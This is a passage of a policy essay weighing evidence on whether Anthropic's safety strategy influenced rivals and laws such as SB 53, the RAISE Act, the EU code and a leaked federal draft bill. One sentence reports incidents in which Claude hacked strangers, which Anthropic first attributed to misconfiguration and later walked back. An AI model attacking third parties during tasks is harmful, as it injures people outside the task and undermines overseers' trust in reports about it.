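| Certain types of safety incident | Reportable without actual harm | Reportable only if harm results |
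| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |

The new maximum penalty equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for Anthropic or Google.

In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 and was "not the limiting factor" in the bill's strength. He added in December that Anthropic had produced an earlier, stronger draft that became one of the inputs to the bill, and that Wiener had to compromise to keep at least one other large AI company neutral.

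The official analysis partly supports him. It says the legislature narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and lists Anthropic as a supporter. Those who opposed the bill, or opposed it unless amended, included the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups. But the analysis doesn't say who asked for which cut.

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, including Encode, where Calvin works. He would be a good witness against Amodei, because he knows the bill's history and has criticized Anthropic severely. None of the nine complaints in the post Amodei was answering is about SB 53. This helps Amodei only a little, because the complaints covered roughly the past year and SB 53 had passed slightly earlier. Encode and another sponsor, the Secure AI Project, have since worked on the same side as Anthropic in Massachusetts, which would be a little surprising if they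 thought it had sabotaged their bill in California.

But Anthropic's public requests were modest. In its endorsement, it asked for more detail about companies' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. It didn't ask the legislature to restore the audits or the larger fines, and it praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous bill. A few months earlier, Amodei had written in a newspaper that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency". So he may be right that other companies limited the bill, but the version Anthropic wanted may have been only somewhat stronger. Anthropic could show what it wanted by publishing its draft.

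### What the duty to follow a framework adds

Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, before any other major technology company. It said that under the law, companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). Two months later, it publicly removed the pause commitment from its RSP and gave its reasons. SB 53 wouldn't have required much more. A large developer can still abandon a commitment under the law, but if it significantly changes its framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

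The plan was the "frontier compliance framework" that Calvin criticized, and it is separate from the RSP. A developer can therefore put its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and more modest ones in the document it uses to comply with the law. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. This offers some protection against false claims in either document, but it doesn't require a company to promise more.

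The law may also miss some of the most capable models. Its definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26 operations, which most of the 2026 Claude models reportedly didn't reach. The statute counts later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as the original training, so no one can be sure those models fall outside the definition unless Anthropic's figures count them too. Anthropic warned in its endorsement that the threshold might miss powerful models, and its June 2026 proposal for a federal law uses a threshold ten times lower.

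### New York

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required safety protocols and, unlike SB 53, prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticized the bill, writing that it could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations and that this was "a real risk to smaller companies". Its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, replied that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing for training. Bores was right about the threshold, and Clark's objection looks like the standard industry complaint about burdens on startups, which the bill didn't cover.

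Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought most of it into line with SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. New York kept a few stricter rules, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Anthropic welcomed the result and in February 2026 listed the act among the laws its RSP had helped to inform. If that is true, ideas from the voluntary frameworks reached a second state's law, but in a form that displaced a stronger rule.

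### The European code

The European Union's AI Act already imposed duties on developers of the most capable models, and its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply. Independent experts wrote the Code, and Yoshua Bengio helped lead work on the safety chapter. Signatories must write a safety framework, define risk levels, and proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. That last requirement is closer to the old RSP's promise to stop than anything in SB 53, although a company still makes the first judgment about its own model.

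Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, although five months earlier it had published a voluntary framework with its own version of the same obligations. The act's duties still apply to Meta, so its refusal is a good argument for having the act as well as the code.

What Anthropic asked for during the drafting is harder to trace than what it asked for in California. Critics say that European policymakers and people at non-profits heard its representatives argue privately against government-required RSPs, using much the same points as OpenAI. In May 2025 someone warned members of Anthropic's board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust that the company might be planning to work with other developers to weaken or kill the code. We don't know who made these claims, and a warning about a plan doesn't prove that Anthropic carried it out.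 If the reports of private opposition are accurate, though, Anthropic later took credit for a requirement that its lobbyists had resisted.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it isn't evidence that voluntary practice became law, but it reached companies that had lagged behind. The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. California had dropped its audit requirement a year earlier because of industry opposition.

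In his November essay, Amodei noted that the accord resembled his own proposal for outside evaluators, but he didn't claim to have caused it. The administration had its own reasons to act after the summer's security incidents, and had already shown with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it was willing to intervene. The accord has no penalties of its own. If a company misses the December deadline, the administration's response will show how binding the commitments are.

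### The draft bill that leaked

Anthropic's federal proposals became much more ambitious in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the Advanced AI Framework Anthropic published in June. The framework would let governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and impose penalties that rise with a company's global revenue. That month Anthropic also urged Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal* (2026).

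On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model. Independent evaluators would check the developers and report any imminent risk within 72 hours, but the developers could pay the evaluators.

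*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a newer Illinois law, SB 315. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which Calvin thought would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Anyone could register as an evaluator without meeting a standard, so Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe. Hashim did find the draft better than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research.

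Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft turned the June proposals into legislative language and left out things the company eventually wants in law. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws. He defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and the government could abuse it. He added that the thresholds for damage and injury came from California law.

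Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the reply missed the point. Some AI accidents might be irreversible, so he wanted the government to be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court afterward. He noted that the White House had already done something like this to Fable 5, but in a worse and more improvised way. That episode gave Anthropic an obvious reason to want a court involved, and Mowshowitz suspected the company was putting its business interests first.

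Amodei went further than Cimino in admitting mistakes. He wrote in December that the override of state laws was too broad and that Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill. He had not read it, because he didn't regard it as a serious attempt to pass a law. He still prefers courts, arguing that an agency with unlimited discretion can become lax, while one that has to justify its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous. He may be right about agencies in general, but his argument doesn't explain why the text would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on the market, which was another of Calvin's objections.

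The leaked draft is the best evidence about Anthropic's lobbying because it shows what the company was asking for in private. Amodei accepts that, on state laws, the private request was worse than the public position. This makes it harder to take his word that the unpublished SB 53 draft was stronger than the law. He describes the leaked text as a small part of Anthropic's policy work, and other evidence partly supports this. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a safety bill that OpenAI objected to, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. In February it had pledged $20 million to a group backing candidates who favor safety rules, though an opposing group planned to spend $125 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

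Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that three senators were close to proposing an AI safety bill, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said the same bill was the only one with a chance before 2027. The headline alone doesn't show why Anthropic disagreed. If it thought the bill was too weak, or overrode too much state law, the delay would count in its favor, but if it objected to strict rules, the delay would support its critics.

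### A floor or a ceiling

A law that requires what the leading developers already do can stop them from dropping those practices and force less careful companies to adopt them. But it can also lock in whatever the developers found convenient, by making legislators feel that they have dealt with the problem and by giving the industry a mild standard to cite when it opposes stricter ones.

SB 53 is somewhat useful as a minimum standard. A large developer that launched a covered model without a safety report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now be breaking the law. But the standard is low, and most of the companies near the frontier had safety frameworks before the law existed. To find out whether it raised anyone's standards, we would have to look for burdensome practices that Meta or xAI adopted to comply with it.

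What happened to SB 53's definitions and limits supports the lock-in reading. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then dropped its rule against releasing unreasonably risky models, and Anthropic copied California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion into its federal draft. California had used those thresholds mainly to decide which risks companies must plan for and disclose. In the draft, they would have limited when the government could block a model, where a high threshold does much more harm.

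However, other states have not treated SB 53 as an upper limit. Amodei says its passage allowed Anthropic to promote stronger bills in five states, including Florida and Massachusetts, and that the company played a key role in Illinois, which he thinks now has the strongest law in the country. As long as states can go further than California, a weak first law does limited damage. A federal law that overrides state laws and can't be updated is much more likely to lock in current practice, and the leaked draft had both features. Amodei now says federal rules should mainly set a minimum.

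David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, instead accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", using fear to get strict rules that only it can easily follow (Fortune, 2026). SB 53 is poor evidence for this, since its main duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue and Anthropic's large rivals can easily afford to comply. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that are too strict, while the safety advocates think it settles for rules that are too weak. Being criticized from both sides doesn't show that Anthropic has found the right balance, because the two accusations are about different laws and different victims.

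### Whether needing a law counts against the strategy

The California legislature called voluntary frameworks a best practice, but found that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. This finding fits Anthropic's plan, in which law was always supposed to be the last stage. It is more of a problem for the claim that competition can spread responsible practices through the industry. Amodei still describes the race to the top as using "market-like forces" to do this, but legislators would have had less need to act if those forces were strong enough.

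Tegmark argues that AI companies should have asked the government early on to turn their voluntary promises into law for everyone, but instead they resisted binding rules. With such a law, no company would have had to fear that a less careful rival would overtake it, and the race might have been prevented.

The dates give this argument some support. In July 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that the law should require models to be tested and audited during training and to meet certain standards before release. According to Holden Karnofsky, the prospects for aggressive regulation were near their peak that autumn. But when California considered a bill with enforceable standards the next year, Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement. It supported a transparency law in 2025, but did not call again for mandatory testing and the power to block models until 2026, when both Anthropic and the companies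 it hoped to restrain were far larger.

Amodei would answer that Anthropic had about 500 people in 2024 and could not have brought the other companies along. That seems right about Anthropic alone. Tegmark's scenario needs OpenAI and Google to join in, and Amodei says they strongly opposed even the amended SB 1047. An American law probably wouldn't have stopped a race that included Chinese developers either, though it could have slowed the leading companies. But Anthropic never tested how much an early, unqualified endorsement would have achieved. In a cautious letter 39 days before Newsom vetoed the bill, it told him it wasn't sure he should sign.

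## Costly decisions and the testimony of insiders

Amodei answers critics of Anthropic's lobbying partly by listing what the company has given up for safety. Such a list can be better evidence than a promise, because a developer that makes a sacrifice an indifferent one would never make probably cares about safety. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal.

Whether a decision passes this test depends on what the company gets back. Suppose the decision costs C in lost business and brings in R through a better reputation, easier hiring and friendlier officials. A company indifferent to safety makes the decision only if R is greater than C. A company that also values the added safety at V makes it if R + V is greater than C. The decision therefore distinguishes the two companies only when C is between R and R + V.

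In a hypothetical case, a delay costs a company $500 million and earns it $200 million in goodwill. A company indifferent to safety would not delay, but one that values the extra safety at $400 million would. If the goodwill were worth $600 million, both companies would delay, and outsiders would learn nothing about their motives.

This is awkward for Amodei, who also argues that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers. When these benefits outweigh a practice's drawbacks, even indifferent rivals have a reason to copy it, but it no longer shows that Anthropic means well. Practices that hurt the business overall are good evidence of sincerity, but the most impressive of these sacrifices may be the least likely to spread, because indifferent rivals won't copy them unless someone reduces the burden or a law requires them.

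In either case, the sacrifice is evidence only about Anthropic. A company could give up revenue for years while its competitors took the customers and changed nothing. Showing that Anthropic started a race to the top also requires evidence that a rival responded.

### Nine criticisms and nine sacrifices

On October 19, 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that Anthropic was still not engaging with the central objections to its leaked bill. He asked what kind of company Anthropic is and named nine things it had done, in a list that Mowshowitz reproduces.

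Four of Calvin's complaints were about speed. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion worth of computing, spends heavily on computing to accelerate AI research, and reports that Claude leads 26% of its AI development tasks. Calvin also objected to version 3.0 of the RSP and to the separate compliance framework. His other complaints were about what Anthropic had told outsiders. It wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked this back. After the White House accord, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". It also circulated the leaked bill.

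Amodei replied two days later. He said the four items about speed were ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and he defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better and took responsibility for them. As Mowshowitz reads him, Amodei doesn't think a company should aim for zero errors.

"Ordinary business" is a reasonable answer to a charge of hypocrisy, at least for the months before Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It doesn't answer the acceleration claim, because those critics object to the ordinary business of a frontier developer. The remark about second place is also hard to reconcile with a footnote to Amodei's November essay, where he wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. That concession supports the people who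 wanted Anthropic to stay slightly behind the frontier.

Amodei then cited nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The table sorts them by what they could be evidence of.

| Decision | Main cost to Anthropic | Rival response to look for | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict biology safeguards | Customers who want looser filters | An equally broad filter | Cost borne |
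| Delaying Mythos | Part of a several-month lead | A rival delaying a model without an incident of its own | Cost borne |
| Refusing Chinese-controlled customers | Lost sales | The same rule at a rival | Cost borne |
| Clash with the Department of War | Government business and goodwill | A rival accepting a similar clash | Cost borne |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | About $75 billion at the IPO valuation | A similar gift | Cost borne |
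| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Political risk | Support for equally strong laws | Cost borne |
| Publishing long safety reports | Staff time and embarrassing findings | Equally frank reports | Rival response |
| Supporting export controls | Hard to separate from the benefit of weaker Chinese competitors | Support for the same controls | Neither, so far |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Little | Support for the same proposals | Neither, so far |

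The figure for the stock comes from the initial valuation of $1.5 trillion in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The gift is enormous and could do a lot of good without making anyone's models safer.

Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions came at substantial cost and doesn't think any of them was a "nefarious scheme". But he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. This matters for the test because a company gives up less by a forced decision than it appears to. For example, a company with too little computing power to serve a new model to everyone would lose little by delaying it. Amodei, by contrast, says (as Constantin reports) that the Mythos delay probably sacrificed "a significant chunk" of Anthropic's lead. To know whose account is closer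 to the truth, outsiders would need the company's internal forecasts from before the decision.

The safety reports are the most likely to have drawn a response, since anyone can compare them with rivals' reports. But OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, before Claude 2 existed, so Anthropic can't claim to have started the general practice of publishing them. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls, so in that case a rival moved away from Anthropic's position.

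Amodei said his list far outweighed Calvin's. This seems hard to check, because his items are losses to Anthropic, while most of Calvin's matter for their effects on everyone else. More importantly for the race to the top, the two men were arguing about Anthropic's character, and none of the eighteen items is a case of a rival becoming safer or hurrying because of Anthropic.

Evidence about Anthropic's character may settle less than either side hopes. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) suggests that the company's sincere belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. Thompson finds Anthropic's actions understandable for a company in its economic position, and only its justifications unusual. If he is right, Anthropic could pass every costly-signal test and still compete as hard as a company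 that failed them all.

### Former employees

Shaya Zarkesh describes much the same thing from the inside in a letter of November 2026. Zarkesh accepts that the founders were sincere and that Amodei is driven by "an immense care for the world", but argues that people who believe Anthropic is likelier than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind.

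According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh joined seven months after Claude 3 launched, so can speak from experience only about the later part of this history.

The statements about rivals need similar care. Zarkesh says that hundreds of conversations after leaving, including some with employees of other developers, strengthened earlier reservations. Those conversations make the charge that Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI and Google more than a guess, but the charge would be much stronger with an example, such as a named product or a decision that a rival changed. The same applies to the complaint that Anthropic's hawkish attitude has hampered cooperation. If that complaint is true, Anthropic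 has been antagonizing the companies it hoped to lead by example.

In the letter, Zarkesh also called OpenAI's decision to publish its pretraining losses "a true olive branch" and feared that Anthropic would find it hard to extend trust in return. About a week later, Anthropic published its own figures. That counts against Zarkesh's fear, but Anthropic also objected to using loss as a limit, and Zarkesh had predicted perfectly reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism. A better test will be whether Anthropic accepts a limit that puts it at a disadvantage.

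Besides the precedents Anthropic set, Zarkesh praises its published alignment research, its work with politicians and its sacrifices, including the delay to its next pretraining run. Anthropic announced the delay four days after the letter first appeared, so Zarkesh evidently added that praise in the December 1 update. Because Zarkesh is a critic who revised a public letter in Anthropic's favor, the letter's other points are easier to believe.

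Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, can compare it with OpenAI, where he previously did research on training models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports his view that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race because they thought no rival would act as responsibly.

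Coxon and Zarkesh seem to disagree about Anthropic's rivals. Zarkesh saw the company's competitors "come to share many of its concerns", as we would expect if Anthropic had influenced them. Coxon didn't see this at OpenAI, but his experience there was older, and the break-ins and pauses of 2026 may have changed minds since. Neither of them says that Anthropic was the reason for any change.

Two current employees publicly backed parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If other developers share that fear, Anthropic's example has not given them much confidence in one another. In the model of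 Askell and colleagues, that confidence makes caution worthwhile.

Not every former employee is hostile. Ivan Vendrov, who was at Anthropic about three years ago, titled his essay *Anthropic are the Good Guys*. But Vendrov (2026) also recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralyzed him there and that he now finds all over the San Francisco Bay Area, so he is hard to classify as either a supporter or a critic.

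### The statement and Soares's essay

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". It also says that the company uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

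Some signers have worked for competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Gretchen Krueger is a former OpenAI researcher. They might know why a rival adopted a safeguard or hurried a launch, but the statement doesn't draw on that knowledge. Most of the others are academics, campaigners, writers and technology founders. A Fields medalist's signature shows that a very intelligent person is worried, but it doesn't help us find out why OpenAI wrote a safety framework in 2023.

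The signers also don't share one view of what Anthropic did wrong. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, points out that they include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Their objection presumably wasn't that Anthropic had sped up the race. The statement introduces its charges by saying that Anthropic "and its rivals" are racing, but doesn't say which of them made the others go faster.

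Its accusation that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair about the most important change, version 3.0, which the company announced publicly. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accompanied the statement and objected to the contrast between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. According to Constantin, it charges that the company warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. This charge is the most relevant to acceleration, because if investors reward Anthropic for that pitch, OpenAI has a good reason to make a similar one before its own stock offering.

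Nate Soares signed the statement and the next day published his essay, which objects to how Anthropic's leaders talk as well as to what they build. Soares says that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that description almost immediately. Soares's complaint bears on Anthropic's influence because the company says it wants the public and its rivals to take the danger seriously, and an evasive answer on television works against that. The episode is also a good reason to read what departing employees wrote instead of relying on their former employer's summary.

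Several of these critics have appeared in this debate before. Max Tegmark and Mikhail Samin, who also signed the statement, had both already criticized Anthropic's lobbying or leadership. A reader who treats the essay, the earlier criticisms and the signatures as independent testimony will count some people twice.

### People who credit Anthropic with influence

CA23 makes the opposite case more directly than most outsiders, calling Anthropic's strategy "deeply flawed". It describes the strategy as racing to the most capable AI the company thinks it can control, then using its lead to do alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. The essay concedes that Anthropic probably improved some competitors' practices, and it calls commercial success "extremely useful" for influencing policy. Neither point answers its largest objection, because better practices at OpenAI would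 not help much if Anthropic reached the most dangerous stage with only a few weeks to spare.

An earlier forum post, *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, says that Anthropic's presence at the frontier improved OpenAI's alignment research and commitments. But it also says that OpenAI might be investing less in alignment than it would with a larger lead, partly because of Anthropic and partly because of Google DeepMind. Someone inside OpenAI could check the second claim by comparing the budget for alignment research before and after Claude 3.

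Amodei makes the most specific claim, that rivals become more interested in a practice once recruits cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. Recruits would have given this reason to recruiters or managers at rivals, so there should be many witnesses on both sides. Amodei is not the best witness, because he usually has to infer what happened inside the other company. He could also easily remember the cases where a rival took an interest and forget the ones where nothing happened.

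Even an insider's sincere account of Anthropic's influence may describe only some of its rivals. *Don't rely on a race to the top* distinguishes between creating pressure to be safer and ensuring that nobody acts unsafely. For example, a former OpenAI manager could truthfully credit Anthropic for a safeguard that a less careful company never considered.

### What rivals say about their own decisions

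Testimony from insiders at rival companies would be the most telling evidence, but there is very little of it. OpenAI has usually cited its own test results and accidents as the reasons for its safeguards and pauses. No executive at OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI appears to have said publicly that the company adopted a particular safeguard because Anthropic had it.

Rivals have agreed with Anthropic in more general terms. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's September proposal to slow down. They gave up nothing by agreeing. Karpf also observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal, and a slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would suit the leader best. OpenAI would have had more to lose by acting on it, so a binding promise from Altman would have been a greater sacrifice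 than Amodei's proposal was.

The timing also weakens the idea that Amodei persuaded OpenAI. Nolan reports that on September 6, six days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that racing toward self-improving AI was risky and that he favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Anthropic may still have influenced Pachocki earlier, because it had called in June for a way to pause.

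Customer pressure is sometimes enough to explain why a company fixes its model. *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes the chief executive of an AI company promising on a Sunday that fixes were coming, "some today", because people were upset that a model was unreliable. Competition adds to this pressure because unhappy customers can switch to Claude, but any good alternative would have the same effect, whether or not its maker cared about safety.

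Executives occasionally admit that a competitor changed their schedule. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is good evidence for the mechanism critics describe, in which competitive pressure leads OpenAI to bring launches forward. A similar message about Claude would be close to the conclusive evidence that the acceleration claim needs.

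Lawsuits may eventually produce internal records of these decisions. Hiscott and Hendrycks report new cases against AI companies over loss of control of their models. Plaintiffs could ask for messages about why a company shortened its tests or chose a launch date. But their lawyers will look for evidence of haste and are less likely to ask who first suggested a good safeguard. Court exhibits could therefore make the acceleration claim look stronger than the race to the top simply because lawyers looked harder for evidence of it.

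### How far to trust each witness

Current employees know the most about Anthropic and have the most to lose. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a stake of one thousandth of one percent is worth $15 million. Friendship and belief in the mission may matter as much as money. Zarkesh describes how deeply uncomfortable it was to consider that work done for altruistic reasons might be harmful. Hubinger and Marks show that staff can still say alarming things about AI in public. It is probably harder for staff to say that Anthropic made the danger worse, because they would be criticizing their own and their colleagues' work rather than AI in general.

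Some staff also let the company see what they write before they publish it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) discloses that he showed the post to communications staff at both organizations, and says he was speaking only for himself. Showing them the post was a normal courtesy, and he deserves credit for disclosing it. But writers may leave things out when they know colleagues will read the draft, and readers can't see those omissions.

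People who leave are freer to speak, but the ones who publish are not typical. Suppose 100 people leave, of whom 20 think the company does harm and 80 don't. If six of the critics and two of the others write about it, three quarters of the published accounts will be hostile, although only a fifth of those who left were critics. The people who stay aren't typical either, because those with the strongest doubts are more likely to leave. Zarkesh says few people leave Anthropic, so each letter gets a lot of attention and may represent very few colleagues.

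Former employees can also have a financial reason not to criticize the company, because people who leave technology companies often keep shares they have earned. Zarkesh published a week after the IPO, when a loss of confidence in Anthropic would have cost its shareholders money.

We should be more skeptical when a rival's staff say that Anthropic made them hurry than when they say it made them safer. An OpenAI manager gains nothing by telling customers that a competitor taught the company to be careful, so such an admission would be strong evidence, while silence is weak evidence that Anthropic had no influence. Blaming a competitor for haste is more comfortable, because it makes a choice look like a necessity. An admission that the company cut its tests short is still believable, since it exposes the company to regulators and lawsuits.

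Hindsight can distort anyone's memory. People who dealt with Anthropic in 2023 may remember it as more influential than it seemed at the time, because it has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world. Former employees who have changed their minds about the company may see an early compromise as the start of a pattern that nobody noticed then. An email written before the outcome was known is better evidence than either recollection.

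### What an interview study would ask

A systematic study could correct for some of these biases by interviewing people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI about the same set of decisions. It should interview the people who approved each decision, the engineers who carried it out, and those who argued against it. Researchers would have to choose the decisions in advance, so they couldn't pick the ones where Anthropic's influence was already well known. The researchers should also include practices that rivals considered and rejected, such as a near-total block on biology questions.

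Interviewers would begin without mentioning Anthropic. If they opened by asking how much it had influenced a safety framework, many people would politely find some influence. Better questions would be:

- When did work on this begin, and who first proposed it?
- Which companies, officials, customers or incidents did people mention in the discussions?
- What did the company expect it to cost, and did that estimate change after a competitor had done it?
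- What launch date did the team have before the competitor's announcement, and what date did it have a month later?
- What was the strongest argument against the decision, and what overcame it?
- Would the company have made the same decision that year if Anthropic had not acted? What about Google or the British government?
- Which document from the time would show whether this account is right?

The question about Google and the British government is for comparison. If interviewees call every influence decisive, their answers about Anthropic are weak evidence. The researchers should also ask for the documents before the interviews where possible, because people remember more accurately when they have just reread their own emails.

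Amodei's claim about recruits needs its own interviews. Researchers could draw a random sample of people who chose Anthropic over a rival, ask which practice they mentioned when they declined the rival's offer, and then ask the rival's recruiter whether anyone passed this on to a manager. If most recruiters never did, Amodei's mechanism is weaker than he thinks. If several can point to a policy that changed within months, the mechanism does lead to safer practices at companies that would rather not advertise its influence.

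Such a study would need to protect the people who take part. Companies would have to waive confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements for the interviews, and the researchers would have to publish without naming individuals. Two people who didn't conduct the interviews could separately score how much each account credits competitors, with the developers' names removed where possible. No developer should pay for the work or approve the results. Anthropic could start by releasing its own former employees from any restrictions, which would make it more awkward for OpenAI and Google to refuse.
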